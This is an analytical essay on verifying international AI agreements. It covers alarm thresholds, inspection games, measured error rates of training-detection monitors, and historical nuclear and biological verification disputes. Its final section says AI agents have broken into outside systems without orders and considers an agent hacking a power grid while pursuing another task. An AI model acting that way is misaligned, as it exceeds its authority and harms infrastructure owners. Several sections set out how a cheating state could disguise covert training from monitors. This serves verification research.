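In these calculations, the tests' independence matters more than their accuracy. If the second test is a meter that checks for a heavy, steady load and the third is an infrared camera that checks for waste heat, a cryptocurrency mine will fail both, because nearly all the electricity it draws turns into heat. If every innocent site that fails the second test also fails the third, the third test doesn't help, and the chance that a site failing all the tests is the hidden cluster drops slightly, from about 46 per cent to 44 per cent, because the hidden cluster might pass the third test. If half of those innocent sites fail both tests for the same reason, the third test raises the chance only to 60 per cent.

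A much cruder test does better if it fails for different reasons. Suppose A checks customs records for shipments of chips to the site, and this catches only 70 per cent of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 20 per cent of innocent sites. If this third test is independent of the first two, a positive result would raise the chance of a hidden cluster from 46 to 75 per cent.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten methods, from remote sensing and whistleblowers to chips that report their own location, and concluded that none is foolproof. They hope to combine them so that each covers gaps in the others. This reduces missed violations if a cheat who gets past one method is caught by another, but it reduces false alarms only if alarms from different methods have different innocent explanations. Alarms from energy monitoring and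 infrared imaging, two of the ten methods, share many innocent explanations.

### Where to put the level

So far the error rates have been fixed, but A can change them by moving its alarm level. On its original instrument, where innocent sites average 50 and hidden runs 70 with a standard deviation of 10, it should keep raising the level until the harm from the extra misses matches the saving from the avoided false alarms. For these two bell curves, the best level is

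*t* = 60 + 5 × ln(innocent sites per guilty site × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With one guilty site among 1,000, the results are:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best alarm level | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of catching the guilty site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 60 | 159 | 84% |
| 100 times | 71.5 | 16 | 44% |
| 10 times | 83 | 0 or 1 | 10% |

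A has no particular reason to use the 5 per cent false-positive rate that statisticians often choose. If it thinks a missed cluster is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, it should accept 159 false alarms to catch one cluster. If it thinks a miss is only ten times worse, it should hardly use this instrument at all.

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what A does next. A polite question does little harm, an inspection does more, and suspending the agreement does a great deal. So A has no reason to use a single threshold. It can ask questions once a site's score exceeds a low threshold, and reserve any response that hurts B for sites that exceed a high one or have failed several independent tests.

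Users of the same instrument will also want different alarm levels. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) present a program that estimates the probability that a chip is training a model. They expect a regulator looking for covert training to set the level low and accept more false positives. A company that rents out computing power would probably set it higher to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

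### Alarms that accumulate

A also has to test every quarter. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years, or 20 tests, is 64 per cent, which is why an agreement under a grim trigger had a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long. To keep the five-year chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, A would have to cut the rate per test to about 0.26 per cent. That means raising the alarm level on its instrument from about 66 to 78, which lowers the chance of catching a secret run that lasts one quarter from 64 to 21 per cent.

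The 64 per cent holds only if the quarters are independent, but a site with an old cooling system will trip the alarm every quarter, while a modern one may never do so. One investigation can then deal with many future alarms, because A can record the cause and compare the site with its own past instead of with the average site. The record must describe the cause narrowly, because B could hide its next cluster at a site with a blanket exemption.

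### How nuclear inspectors keep accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it has lived with this problem for decades. In a plant that dissolves spent fuel or presses plutonium powder, inspectors cannot count objects. They keep accounts of weight instead, and at the end of each period they calculate the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

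MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Even when nobody has taken any material, MUF comes out somewhat above or below zero because scales aren't perfectly accurate, samples differ from the batch they come from, and material sticks to the inside of pipes. The inspectors estimate the standard deviation of these errors, σ, and investigate if MUF exceeds a chosen multiple of it.

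The IAEA also sets the size of the loss it wants to detect. This *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, which is 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Inspectors then have to balance the size of the loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm, which the agency usually keeps at 5 per cent or less.

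For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, inspectors must set the alarm threshold 1.645 standard deviations (σ) above zero. To be detected 95 per cent of the time, a loss must be another 1.645σ above the threshold, or 3.29σ in total. Detecting 8 kg of missing plutonium with this confidence therefore requires a σ of about 2.4 kg.

A small plant can manage this. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and the IAEA expects a σ of 1 per cent at such plants, which is 80 kg. The smallest loss that the yearly account can reliably reveal is then 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. A diversion of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than if nothing had been diverted. The IAEA therefore supplements the accounts at such plants with seals, cameras and resident inspectors.

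One remedy is to close the accounts more often. The same plant handles about 670 kg in a month, so σ drops to 6.7 kg and a sudden loss of 22 kg becomes detectable. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent. A thief could also take 2 kg a month, too little to stand out in any single account.

Sequential tests deal with both problems by carrying evidence forward. In a common version, Page's test, the inspector keeps a running total. Every month he adds the new MUF, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it has gone below zero. He raises the alarm when the total passes a level chosen to give the accepted number of false alarms over the whole year. Small thefts add up, while chance errors tend to cancel out. The errors from a scale that always reads a little low also add up, so the inspectors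 need to know which of their errors persist from month to month.

Something similar is possible for computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Take a site with 10,000 H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 operations per second at full speed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, and a run of that size would occupy the whole site for 28 hours, or 1.3 per cent of a quarter. If the register's error has a standard deviation of 1 per cent and A accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, A would notice the missing 28 hours only 36 per cent of the time. To detect them 95 per cent of the time, A would need a register with a standard deviation of about 0.4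 per cent. Real runs fall short of full speed and would take longer, which makes them a little easier to detect.

The outcome here depends on the significant quantity, which nobody has settled for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development. Four of them set a strict limit on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At 10^27, the same site would need more than three years for one forbidden run, and even a sloppy register would reveal it. Better algorithms also reduce the computation that a given capability requires, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as now. An agreement would therefore have to revise its significant quantity and every alarm level based on it.

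Accounts of the chips themselves have a larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres and chip sales. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary work for owners nobody has identified, so a gap of this size is almost no evidence about whether B has cheated.

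### When the inspected party reacts

The calculations so far have held B's conduct fixed while A changes its alarm level. But B can learn or guess that level and use it to decide whether cheating is worthwhile. Inspection games model this contest. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir survey them in *Inspection Games* (2002), a chapter in a handbook of game theory.

In the basic game, B complies or cheats, and A chooses a false-alarm rate α, which also determines the missed-violation rate β. Let B gain 1 if it cheats undetected and lose *b* if A catches it. A complying B gets 0, or loses a smaller amount *f* if it has to put up with a false alarm. B then prefers to comply as long as

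−*f* × α ≥ β − *b* × (1 − β).

The left side is what B expects to lose through false alarms if it complies, and the right side is what it expects to gain by cheating, allowing for the chance of getting caught. The table gives the highest whole-number alarm level that still deters B, assuming A uses its original instrument and B loses 0.5 from a false alarm.

| What B loses if A catches it | Highest level that deters B | False alarms | Secret runs caught |
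|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 7% | 69% |
| 1 | 69 | 3% | 54% |
| 2 | 74 | 0.8% | 34% |
| 4 | 78 | 0.3% | 21% |

A can deter violations without catching most of them. If B would lose four times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, a one-in-five chance of detection is enough, and A can set its alarm to give only one false positive every few hundred tests. If the penalty is weak, A needs a more sensitive alarm and has to accept many more false positives.

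Avenhaus and colleagues show that it also matters whether A can commit to its level. Suppose it cannot. If B were certain to comply, every alarm would be false, so A would raise its level until the alarm never sounded, and B would then cheat. If B were certain to cheat, A would lower the level so far that B would do better to comply. In the only stable outcome, A sets the level that makes B indifferent between complying and cheating, and B cheats occasionally. If the penalty is 2 and A loses 0.1 from a false alarm, 0.5 from a violation it catches and 1 from one it misses, B cheats in about 1 per cent of quarters.

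Now suppose A announces its level first and cannot change it. A can choose practically the same level as before, and the announcement alone makes B comply all the time.

Without commitment, the alarm level depends on B's gains and losses, not A's. If false alarms start to do more harm to A, for example by embarrassing its government, the level stays the same and B cheats more often, because A then finds an alarm worth investigating only if cheating is more likely. With commitment, every alarm is false, as in Green and Porter's cartel, so A will be under constant pressure to stop investigating. The parties could resist this by writing the level into the agreement and having a neutral body start each inquiry automatically.

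Under the same theory, a single test of the year's total is the best way to eventually catch a thief who can spread a fixed total loss over the year as he likes. Monthly accounts help the inspector find out sooner, which may matter more for a training run, because a discovery in December is of little use if B finished the model in March.

All this requires A to know roughly what B would gain by cheating. Governments have some idea of this for plutonium. A secret model might turn out to be worth very little or a great deal, so A would be guessing. The safe guess is a large gain, which means setting a lower alarm level and accepting more false alarms.

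### Which error rates anyone has measured

The 95 and 5 per cent figures for the invented screen are assumptions. Researchers have begun to measure such figures for real AI monitoring instruments, though mostly for single chips.

For satellites, the best-known evidence is a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in the available sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They give no false-positive rate. Without one, A cannot work out how much to believe a flag, because a classifier that flagged every large building would also have found every large data centre.

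Building statistics give a rough idea of the false-positive rate to expect. A data centre of 10,000 H100s uses an array of cooling towers, although the building may cover only some 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A cooling tower on a small building is therefore useful evidence of a data centre, with a false-positive rate of perhaps 3 per cent. A data centre of 1,000 chips uses air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket. One of 100 chips fits into a shipping container, and its cooling units are of a kind found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

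Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and substations, which an ordinary office has less need for. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it combines the pictures with building permits and other local legal documents. However, B would be unlikely to file honest documents for a site it meant to hide.

Other facilities can also look like data centres in electricity data. Data centres draw a high and nearly flat load, unlike most commercial buildings, which use less power at night, but so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, and some reach 500 MW, far more than a cluster of 10,000 chips needs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that load size alone cannot identify an AI data centre.

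They also cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW, so 1,000 sites is a realistic number for the invented case. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000. If there were 20,000 candidates and one hidden cluster, A would flag 1,000 innocent sites using the same screen, and each flagged site would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being the right one.

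Error rates are much lower once A has a sensor on the chips themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. However, accuracy combines false alarms and missed detections, and it changes with the mix of work in the sample.

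Rahman and Tajdari report missed training and false alarms separately. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of graphics chip and read the chips' built-in counters of power, temperature and memory use once a second. Their program caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else, a likelihood ratio of 32. These figures are for half-minute samples of undisguised jobs. Disguise lowers the detection rate, to less than half in the hardest cases.

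In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a program only on a chip's declared work (answering users, reading prompts and standing idle) and had it flag anything that departed from this. He set the threshold so that it flagged 5 per cent of the five-second samples in separate recordings of declared work. On a different day, the program wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of text-generation samples and 0.1 per cent of idle ones. It also flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training samples, including those he had disguised in five ways. The false-alarm rate A gets can thus differ from the rate it chose by a factor of ten or more, though in this case it was lower.

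The alarm went off only when three out of five consecutive samples were flagged as suspicious. Under this rule, Kimpson counted one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for only about half an hour, which is too short to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of up to six false alarms per hour.

These measurements were all made on real hardware, but the evidence for a meter on a whole data centre is still simulated. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models the power use of training, which repeats a cycle of heavy calculation and a pause for communication about once a second. The alarm threshold was set so that only 1 per cent of simulated five-minute recordings of permitted work exceeded it. At that threshold, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs. A day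 contains 288 such recordings, so if their errors were independent, a compliant site would almost certainly set off at least one alarm a day. The paper therefore also tests each day as a whole, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which would still mean about one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites.

| Method | Basis | Violations caught | Innocent cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer's satellite classifier, from Koopmanschap and Barten | Measured, small sample | All above 10 MW, none of four below | Not given |
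| Chip counters, Rahman and Tajdari | Measured, nine chip types | 98.9% | 3.06% |
| Current probe, Kimpson | Measured, one chip | At least 99.9% | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle |
| Power meter for a whole site, Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated | At least 96% | 1%, set in advance |
| First screen in the invented case | Assumed | 95% | 5% |
| Second and third tests in the invented case | Assumed | 90% | 2% |

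The measured figures can't be applied directly to a large site, because one false alarm per chip in 8.8 hours would become more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. A would have to pool the readings and react only when many chips look suspicious at the same moment, as they would in a large run. Pooling works well if the chips err independently, but Kimpson found a reason to doubt that they would. When he based the comparison on a few minutes of one day's work, the program flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. If whatever changed between the days, perhaps the temperature or the state of the equipment, affects a whole hall at once, thousands of chips doing permitted work will look suspicious together. Some power-management hardware also produces a slow oscillation that could resemble the rhythm of training. A site with such hardware would trip the meter repeatedly, and the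 later alarms would add no evidence to the first.

A mistake in setting the alarm can also stop it from sounding. In one of Kimpson's trials, the program had learned only what generating text looks like, but the recordings he used to set the alarm level also included idle time. The program scored idle time as so unusual that the level ended up far too high. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test and raised no false alarms. From outside, it looked the same as a perfect monitor at an honest site. Kimpson recommends running known training from time to time to see whether the alarm sounds. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of such samples, while the working one flagged 100 per cent.

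Finally, A could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. Scher and Thiergart propose doing so in a data centre that both parties trust, since the rerun would expose B's code and data. But a rerun of honest training rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Chips round off their results, and thousands of them add up partial sums in an order that varies from run to run, so small differences appear immediately and grow over many steps. A has to decide how much difference to tolerate. If the tolerance is too tight, A will accuse B of falsifying an honest record, and if it is too loose, B can pass off one run as another. The parties could find the right tolerance by repeating training that both know to be honest, on the kinds of chip B actually uses, and recording how far the results drift apart.

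## Weighing an ambiguous signal and a denial

A has received an alarm about one of B's sites, and B says the chips there are serving customers. An analyst on A's side has to judge how much more likely a violation now is and which further observation would most reduce her uncertainty.

### Listing the innocent explanations

To work out the likelihood ratio, she first estimates how probable the evidence is if B is hiding a run. This is fairly easy, because a big training run keeps its chips busy around the clock. Estimating how probable it is if B complies is harder, because a compliant site may be doing several quite different things. The analyst has to estimate the probability of the evidence for each of them and weight it by how common that activity is:

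P(evidence | B complies) = sum over explanations of P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation)

With invented figures, the sum might look like this.

| What a compliant site is doing | Share of compliant sites | Chance of a steep rise, then a flat load for a month | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers who mostly work by day | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Processing customers' large jobs overnight | 20% | 30% | 6% |
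| Testing newly installed chips | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Training several models, each below the threshold | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| All compliant sites | 100% | | 10.7% |

If a hidden run would produce the same readings 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 90/10.7, or about 8. If the analyst had not thought of overnight jobs or small permitted runs, she would have calculated a ratio of about 40, which is five times too high, even though every sensor worked perfectly.

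Another month of readings with the same cause would hardly help her. She needs a measurement that would come out differently for a hidden run than for the most likely innocent explanations. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so a failure in one part stops them all, whereas when one overnight job fails, jobs on other chips carry on. Suppose a meter in each hall would show these simultaneous pauses in 80 per cent of hidden runs but in only 3.5 per cent of the innocent cases that fit the first signal. Seeing the pauses would multiply the odds of a violation by about 23, and not seeing them would cut the odds to about a fifth of what they were.

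### What a denial is worth

Guilty and innocent parties both deny violations, so a denial alone barely changes the odds that a party cheated. An offer of access made with the denial can change them more. If 60 per cent of innocent parties would let A check the meters but only 10 per cent of cheats would, an offer divides the odds by six. A refusal multiplies them by only 2.25, because many innocent parties also have something at the site that they would rather not show.

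B has plausible deniability when the likelihood ratio stays near one on all the evidence that others can see. A careful cheat tries to keep it there by violating the agreement in a way whose traces match permitted conduct. On A's original instrument, compliant sites average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If hidden runs average *d* standard deviations above compliant sites, a hidden run typically multiplies the odds by e^(*d*²/2) in each quarter. An undisguised run averages 70, so *d* is 2, the odds rise about sevenfold per quarter, and the combined ratio would typically exceed 100 after three quarters. If B disguises the run so that it averages 55, the odds rise by 13 per cent per quarter, and A would need 37 quarters to reach a combined ratio of 100, even with independent readings.

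To disguise a violation, B may have to train more slowly, leave chips idle or build more sites than it needs, and it has to fool all of A's instruments at once. An honest B can choose conduct that a cheat would find hard to copy, such as announcing a chip test before it starts.

Analysts who distrust B to different degrees will draw different conclusions from the same evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 8.4, an analyst who began at even odds would put the probability of a violation at 89 per cent, while one who began at 1 in 100 would put it at 8 per cent. Distrust can also distort the ratio itself, because an analyst who takes B for a skilled deceiver may mistakenly count a missing trace as a sign of good concealment. A missing trace is at least as probable if nothing happened, so it can't raise the odds of a violation.

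### The Vela flash, 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect atmospheric nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A nuclear fireball in air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the hot core. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, both parties to the 1963 treaty that bans atmospheric tests. South Africa denied a test, and Israel has never acknowledged one.

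Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and other evidence had confirmed a nuclear test each time. But that record is still compatible with up to about 7 per cent of such signals being false. Most of the 41 came from years when several states tested in the atmosphere. By 1979 only China still did so openly, so a fault that produced one false double flash in a decade had become a serious rival explanation.

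The White House asked a panel under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine the signal. The satellite's two light sensors disagreed about the brightness of the second flash in a way they had not in confirmed tests. The panel thought something close to the satellite might explain this, perhaps sunlight reflecting off debris after a tiny meteoroid hit the satellite. In 1980 it concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. Aircraft had searched for radioactive debris and found none.

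Others read the evidence differently. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that it attributed to an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, and researchers found traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Critics pointed out that a finding against Israel would have been very awkward for President Carter, who had just brokered its peace with Egypt. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. In 2017 and 2018 the physicists Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright re-examined the flash, the sounds and the iodine and argued that the combined evidence pointed to a nuclear test. Many specialists now agree, but no government has confirmed a test.

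### Yellow rain, 1981

In September 1981 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using mould toxins as weapons in South-East Asia, which would have violated the 1972 convention against biological weapons. Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. They brought out leaves with yellow spots, and an American laboratory reported mould toxins in some samples.

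The spots were largely pollen. A group around the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson proposed that they were bee droppings. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them, and the mixture of plants varied from spot to spot, as it would if each came from a different bee. In 1984 members of the group were in Thailand when a shower of droppings fell from bees flying too high for them to see easily. Some American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to the weapon on purpose, but nobody had predicted this before the pollen was found, and it did not explain why the grains were already digested.

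The other evidence weakened too. American army chemists tested many more samples without finding the toxins, and investigators who went back to the refugees found that many accounts were second-hand. The United States has never formally withdrawn the accusation, and a few analysts still defend it.

No one had initially listed bees as a possible explanation. Each piece of evidence had looked damning because the analysts hadn't compared the weapon explanation with any alternative. The Soviet Union didn't think of bees either, and blamed moulds that it said had spread after American forces sprayed herbicides in Vietnam. Few people were convinced. An innocent party may well give a false explanation because it doesn't know the true one, so A should be slow to treat a bad explanation from B as an admission of guilt.

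### The Kara Sea event, 1997

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the test-ban treaty, seismic stations recorded a shock of about magnitude 3.5 in the Russian Arctic. American officials said it looked like an explosion, and they had also seen activity at the nuclear test site on the island of Novaya Zemlya. Russia said the shock was an earthquake.

The location of the shock distinguished between the explanations. When seismologists added data from more stations, they placed the shock under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. A smaller shock had followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. In November a panel convened by the CIA concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity on the island.

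The activity at the site was real, but it had made the signal seem like stronger evidence of a test than it was. The Arctic working season is short, and Russia also carried out permitted experiments there, so the site would probably have been busy in August with or without a test. The panel could clear Russia because the shock was large enough for several stations to record it.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

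In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the 1996 test-ban treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty but not ratified it. It is not in force, so nobody can demand an inspection.

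On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw presented the evidence, a magnitude 2.75 shock at China's Lop Nur test site recorded by a station about 720 kilometres away in Kazakhstan. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

The treaty's monitoring organisation, the CTBTO (2026), had replied to DiNanno on the day of his speech that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. Its network can recognise explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below that level, and that their cause could not be assessed with confidence from this data alone. In an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026),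 the ambassador Li Song cited the first reply to refute the accusation. But the network would not have recognised a test as small as the recorded shock suggests, so the first reply does not rule one out.

The shape of the waves is the best public evidence for the accusation. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake slides one block past another, so explosions tend to produce strong compressional waves and weak shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found this pattern in the signal. But it warned that small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Past tests are a poor guide because they were much larger. Ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), and even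 the weakest would have moved the ground about 140 times as much as this shock did.

The location should have helped, as it did in 1997, but analysts disagree about it. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates lie well over 100 kilometres from the test site. SWP, a German research institute, takes the American claim seriously in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) and places the event beneath the site. It interprets the two shocks as a blast and the later collapse of the cavity. But the CTBTO's two positions are about 60 kilometres apart. If they are roughly right, one cavity cannot explain both shocks. If they are too rough to rule that out, they cannot support a location at the test site either, and the accusation needs better data from another source.

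SWP also argues from the size of the blast. The State Department estimates from the seismic signal that it was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT. A cavity in rock can reduce the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true size would have been 200 to 400 tons, more than permitted experiments produce. But this larger figure assumes that the blast took place in a cavity, which is part of what SWP has to show.

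Small shocks are common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method and found 30 events, 20 of them between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. The timing hints at mines and other industry. A computer produced this list and no analyst has reviewed it, but it suggests that a small shock somewhere in the region on a given day is weak evidence of anything. Nor do the other searches separate the explanations:

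- Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of one tunnel area from March and from three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change, but China could have used another part of the site.
- Nobody has announced any radioactive gas, as Osugi points out. Kitov expects gas to escape through cracks in hard rock but not through thick salt. Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as a salt lake suited to decoupling, whereas Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite or other rock.

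Proof of a nuclear blast would not show whether it was intentional. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that a safety experiment can release more energy than expected, as an American one did in 1957, when it released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT. They add that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so the parties could also disagree about whether a very small blast counts as one.

Each side had reasons to distrust the other before 2026. The State Department had raised concerns in 2020 about digging and explosive chambers at Lop Nur, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. It had also complained that China blocked the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. China has carried out only 45 declared tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and so has more to learn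 from a new one. To Beijing, the accusation looked like a pretext for resuming American tests, which President Trump had called for less than four months earlier.

The public evidence raises the odds of a test somewhat, mainly because of the waves, but falls well short of proof. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of testing Washington accuses China of. The results may reduce some of the uncertainty by showing more clearly what a muffled blast looks like from a distance. Analysts would still need to know how often small earthquakes and mine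 blasts near Lop Nur look the same.

### Evidence that the accuser cannot show

Washington may know more than it has published. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, reported that Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. A government often has good reasons not to disclose such intelligence. If it publishes an intercepted call, the other side will stop using that line, and quoting a document that only five people have read could send the source to prison. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, add that other states may not understand or trust such evidence even when the accuser shares it.

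The same event then has two likelihood ratios, one based on all of A's evidence and one based on what A can publish. Suppose the first is 200, thanks to a source inside B, and the second is only 3. A may be right to be almost certain while outsiders are right to remain unconvinced. A's assurance that it has secret proof changes little for them, because an accuser in bad faith would say the same. B can exploit this gap by demanding that A publish everything, knowing that A will refuse.

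A can use the secret to decide where to look for evidence that it can show. If a source reports that B is training in the east hall, A knows which power line to watch. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how international nuclear inspectors already work from such tips. Intelligence agencies share them voluntarily, and the inspectors then investigate the suspect site themselves. Acting on a tip still carries some risk, since B may wonder why A picked that hall.

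### Training or serving customers

In the invented case, B's explanation could be true even if B is violating the agreement. Customers use the chips mostly by day. If B trains a model at night on the chips they leave idle, the total load stays flat, and B can produce genuine customers and genuine bills. The training only takes longer. Suppose customers take 40 per cent of the capacity of a site with 10,000 H100 chips. With the chips at full speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then take about 47 hours instead of 28, and a run of 10^27 FLOP more than five years instead of three. A low threshold therefore lets B hide a violation this way with little delay.

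Meters and probes that tell training from inference can correctly detect inference but miss that it is part of training. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model accordingly. Writing the answers is physically inference, and it can take up much of the computation. B could generate the answers at a site that never trains anything and send them elsewhere for training. A would have to find out where the answers go. Customers' answers go to many different addresses, while answers for training go in bulk to a few storage sites that B controls. B could show where its answers go with traffic records, though these may reveal who its customers are. The agreement also needs to settle whether generating answers for training counts towards the threshold, or A and B will argue about what the text means.

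### One run at several sites

Ten sites with 1,000 H100 chips each have the same computing power as one site with 10,000. If B splits a run of 10^24 FLOP among them, each does only a tenth of it, and an analyst who judges the sites one at a time may find a ratio near one at every site and close all ten cases. Comparing the sites can provide evidence of the run, because they have to exchange model updates. Data should flow between them at regular intervals, and when one site stops for a repair, the others may soon have to wait.

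Each of these traces can have an innocent cause. Companies copy data between sites as backup, and sites that run the same software often pause for the same update. B can also weaken the traces by letting the sites work alone for longer before they exchange results, although this may make the training less efficient. The most useful evidence probably comes from unplanned events. If a storm cuts the power at one site and the load at nine distant sites drops within seconds, few innocent explanations remain.

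B may also be innocent without knowing what happened. If it rents out chips, one customer could have used all ten sites under different names. B's denial would then be honest, and its billing records might show who was behind the run.

### Who ordered an intrusion

Suppose an attacker breaks into the control system of A's electricity grid, and investigators trace the attack to computers that belong to an AI company in B. AI agents have now broken into outside systems without orders, so A can no longer assume, as it would have a few years ago, that a person planned the attack. B's government may have ordered it. The company's agent may have done it while pursuing some other task. A criminal may have used the company's model through a stolen account. Or B's government may have ordered the attack and used an agent so that it could blame the agent afterwards.

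The addresses and tools that investigators usually rely on could be the same in all four cases. A may learn more from the choice of target. An agent that breaks in on its own is usually after something that helps with its task, such as a password or a file, so its route should make sense given that task. An attacker with orders is more likely to look for ways to switch off the grid and to get back in later. But an agent can also stumble on dangerous controls, and B's planners could make an ordered attack look clumsy.

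The company's own logs would show what instructions the agent received and what it did, but B holds those logs and could alter them. The company could guard against this suspicion by regularly filing a digital fingerprint of its logs with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the text later. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody rewrote the log after the attack, but not that the company recorded everything.

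Every real accident also makes it easier to believe a government that denies ordering an intrusion. Suppose an analyst thinks that 5 per cent of such intrusions happen without orders, and the evidence in this case is twice as probable if there was an order. She would be 97 per cent sure that there was one. If agents acting without orders caused half of such intrusions, the same evidence would leave her only 67 per cent sure. This helps a government whose agents really did escape, but it also helps one that wants to disguise an attack as an accident.

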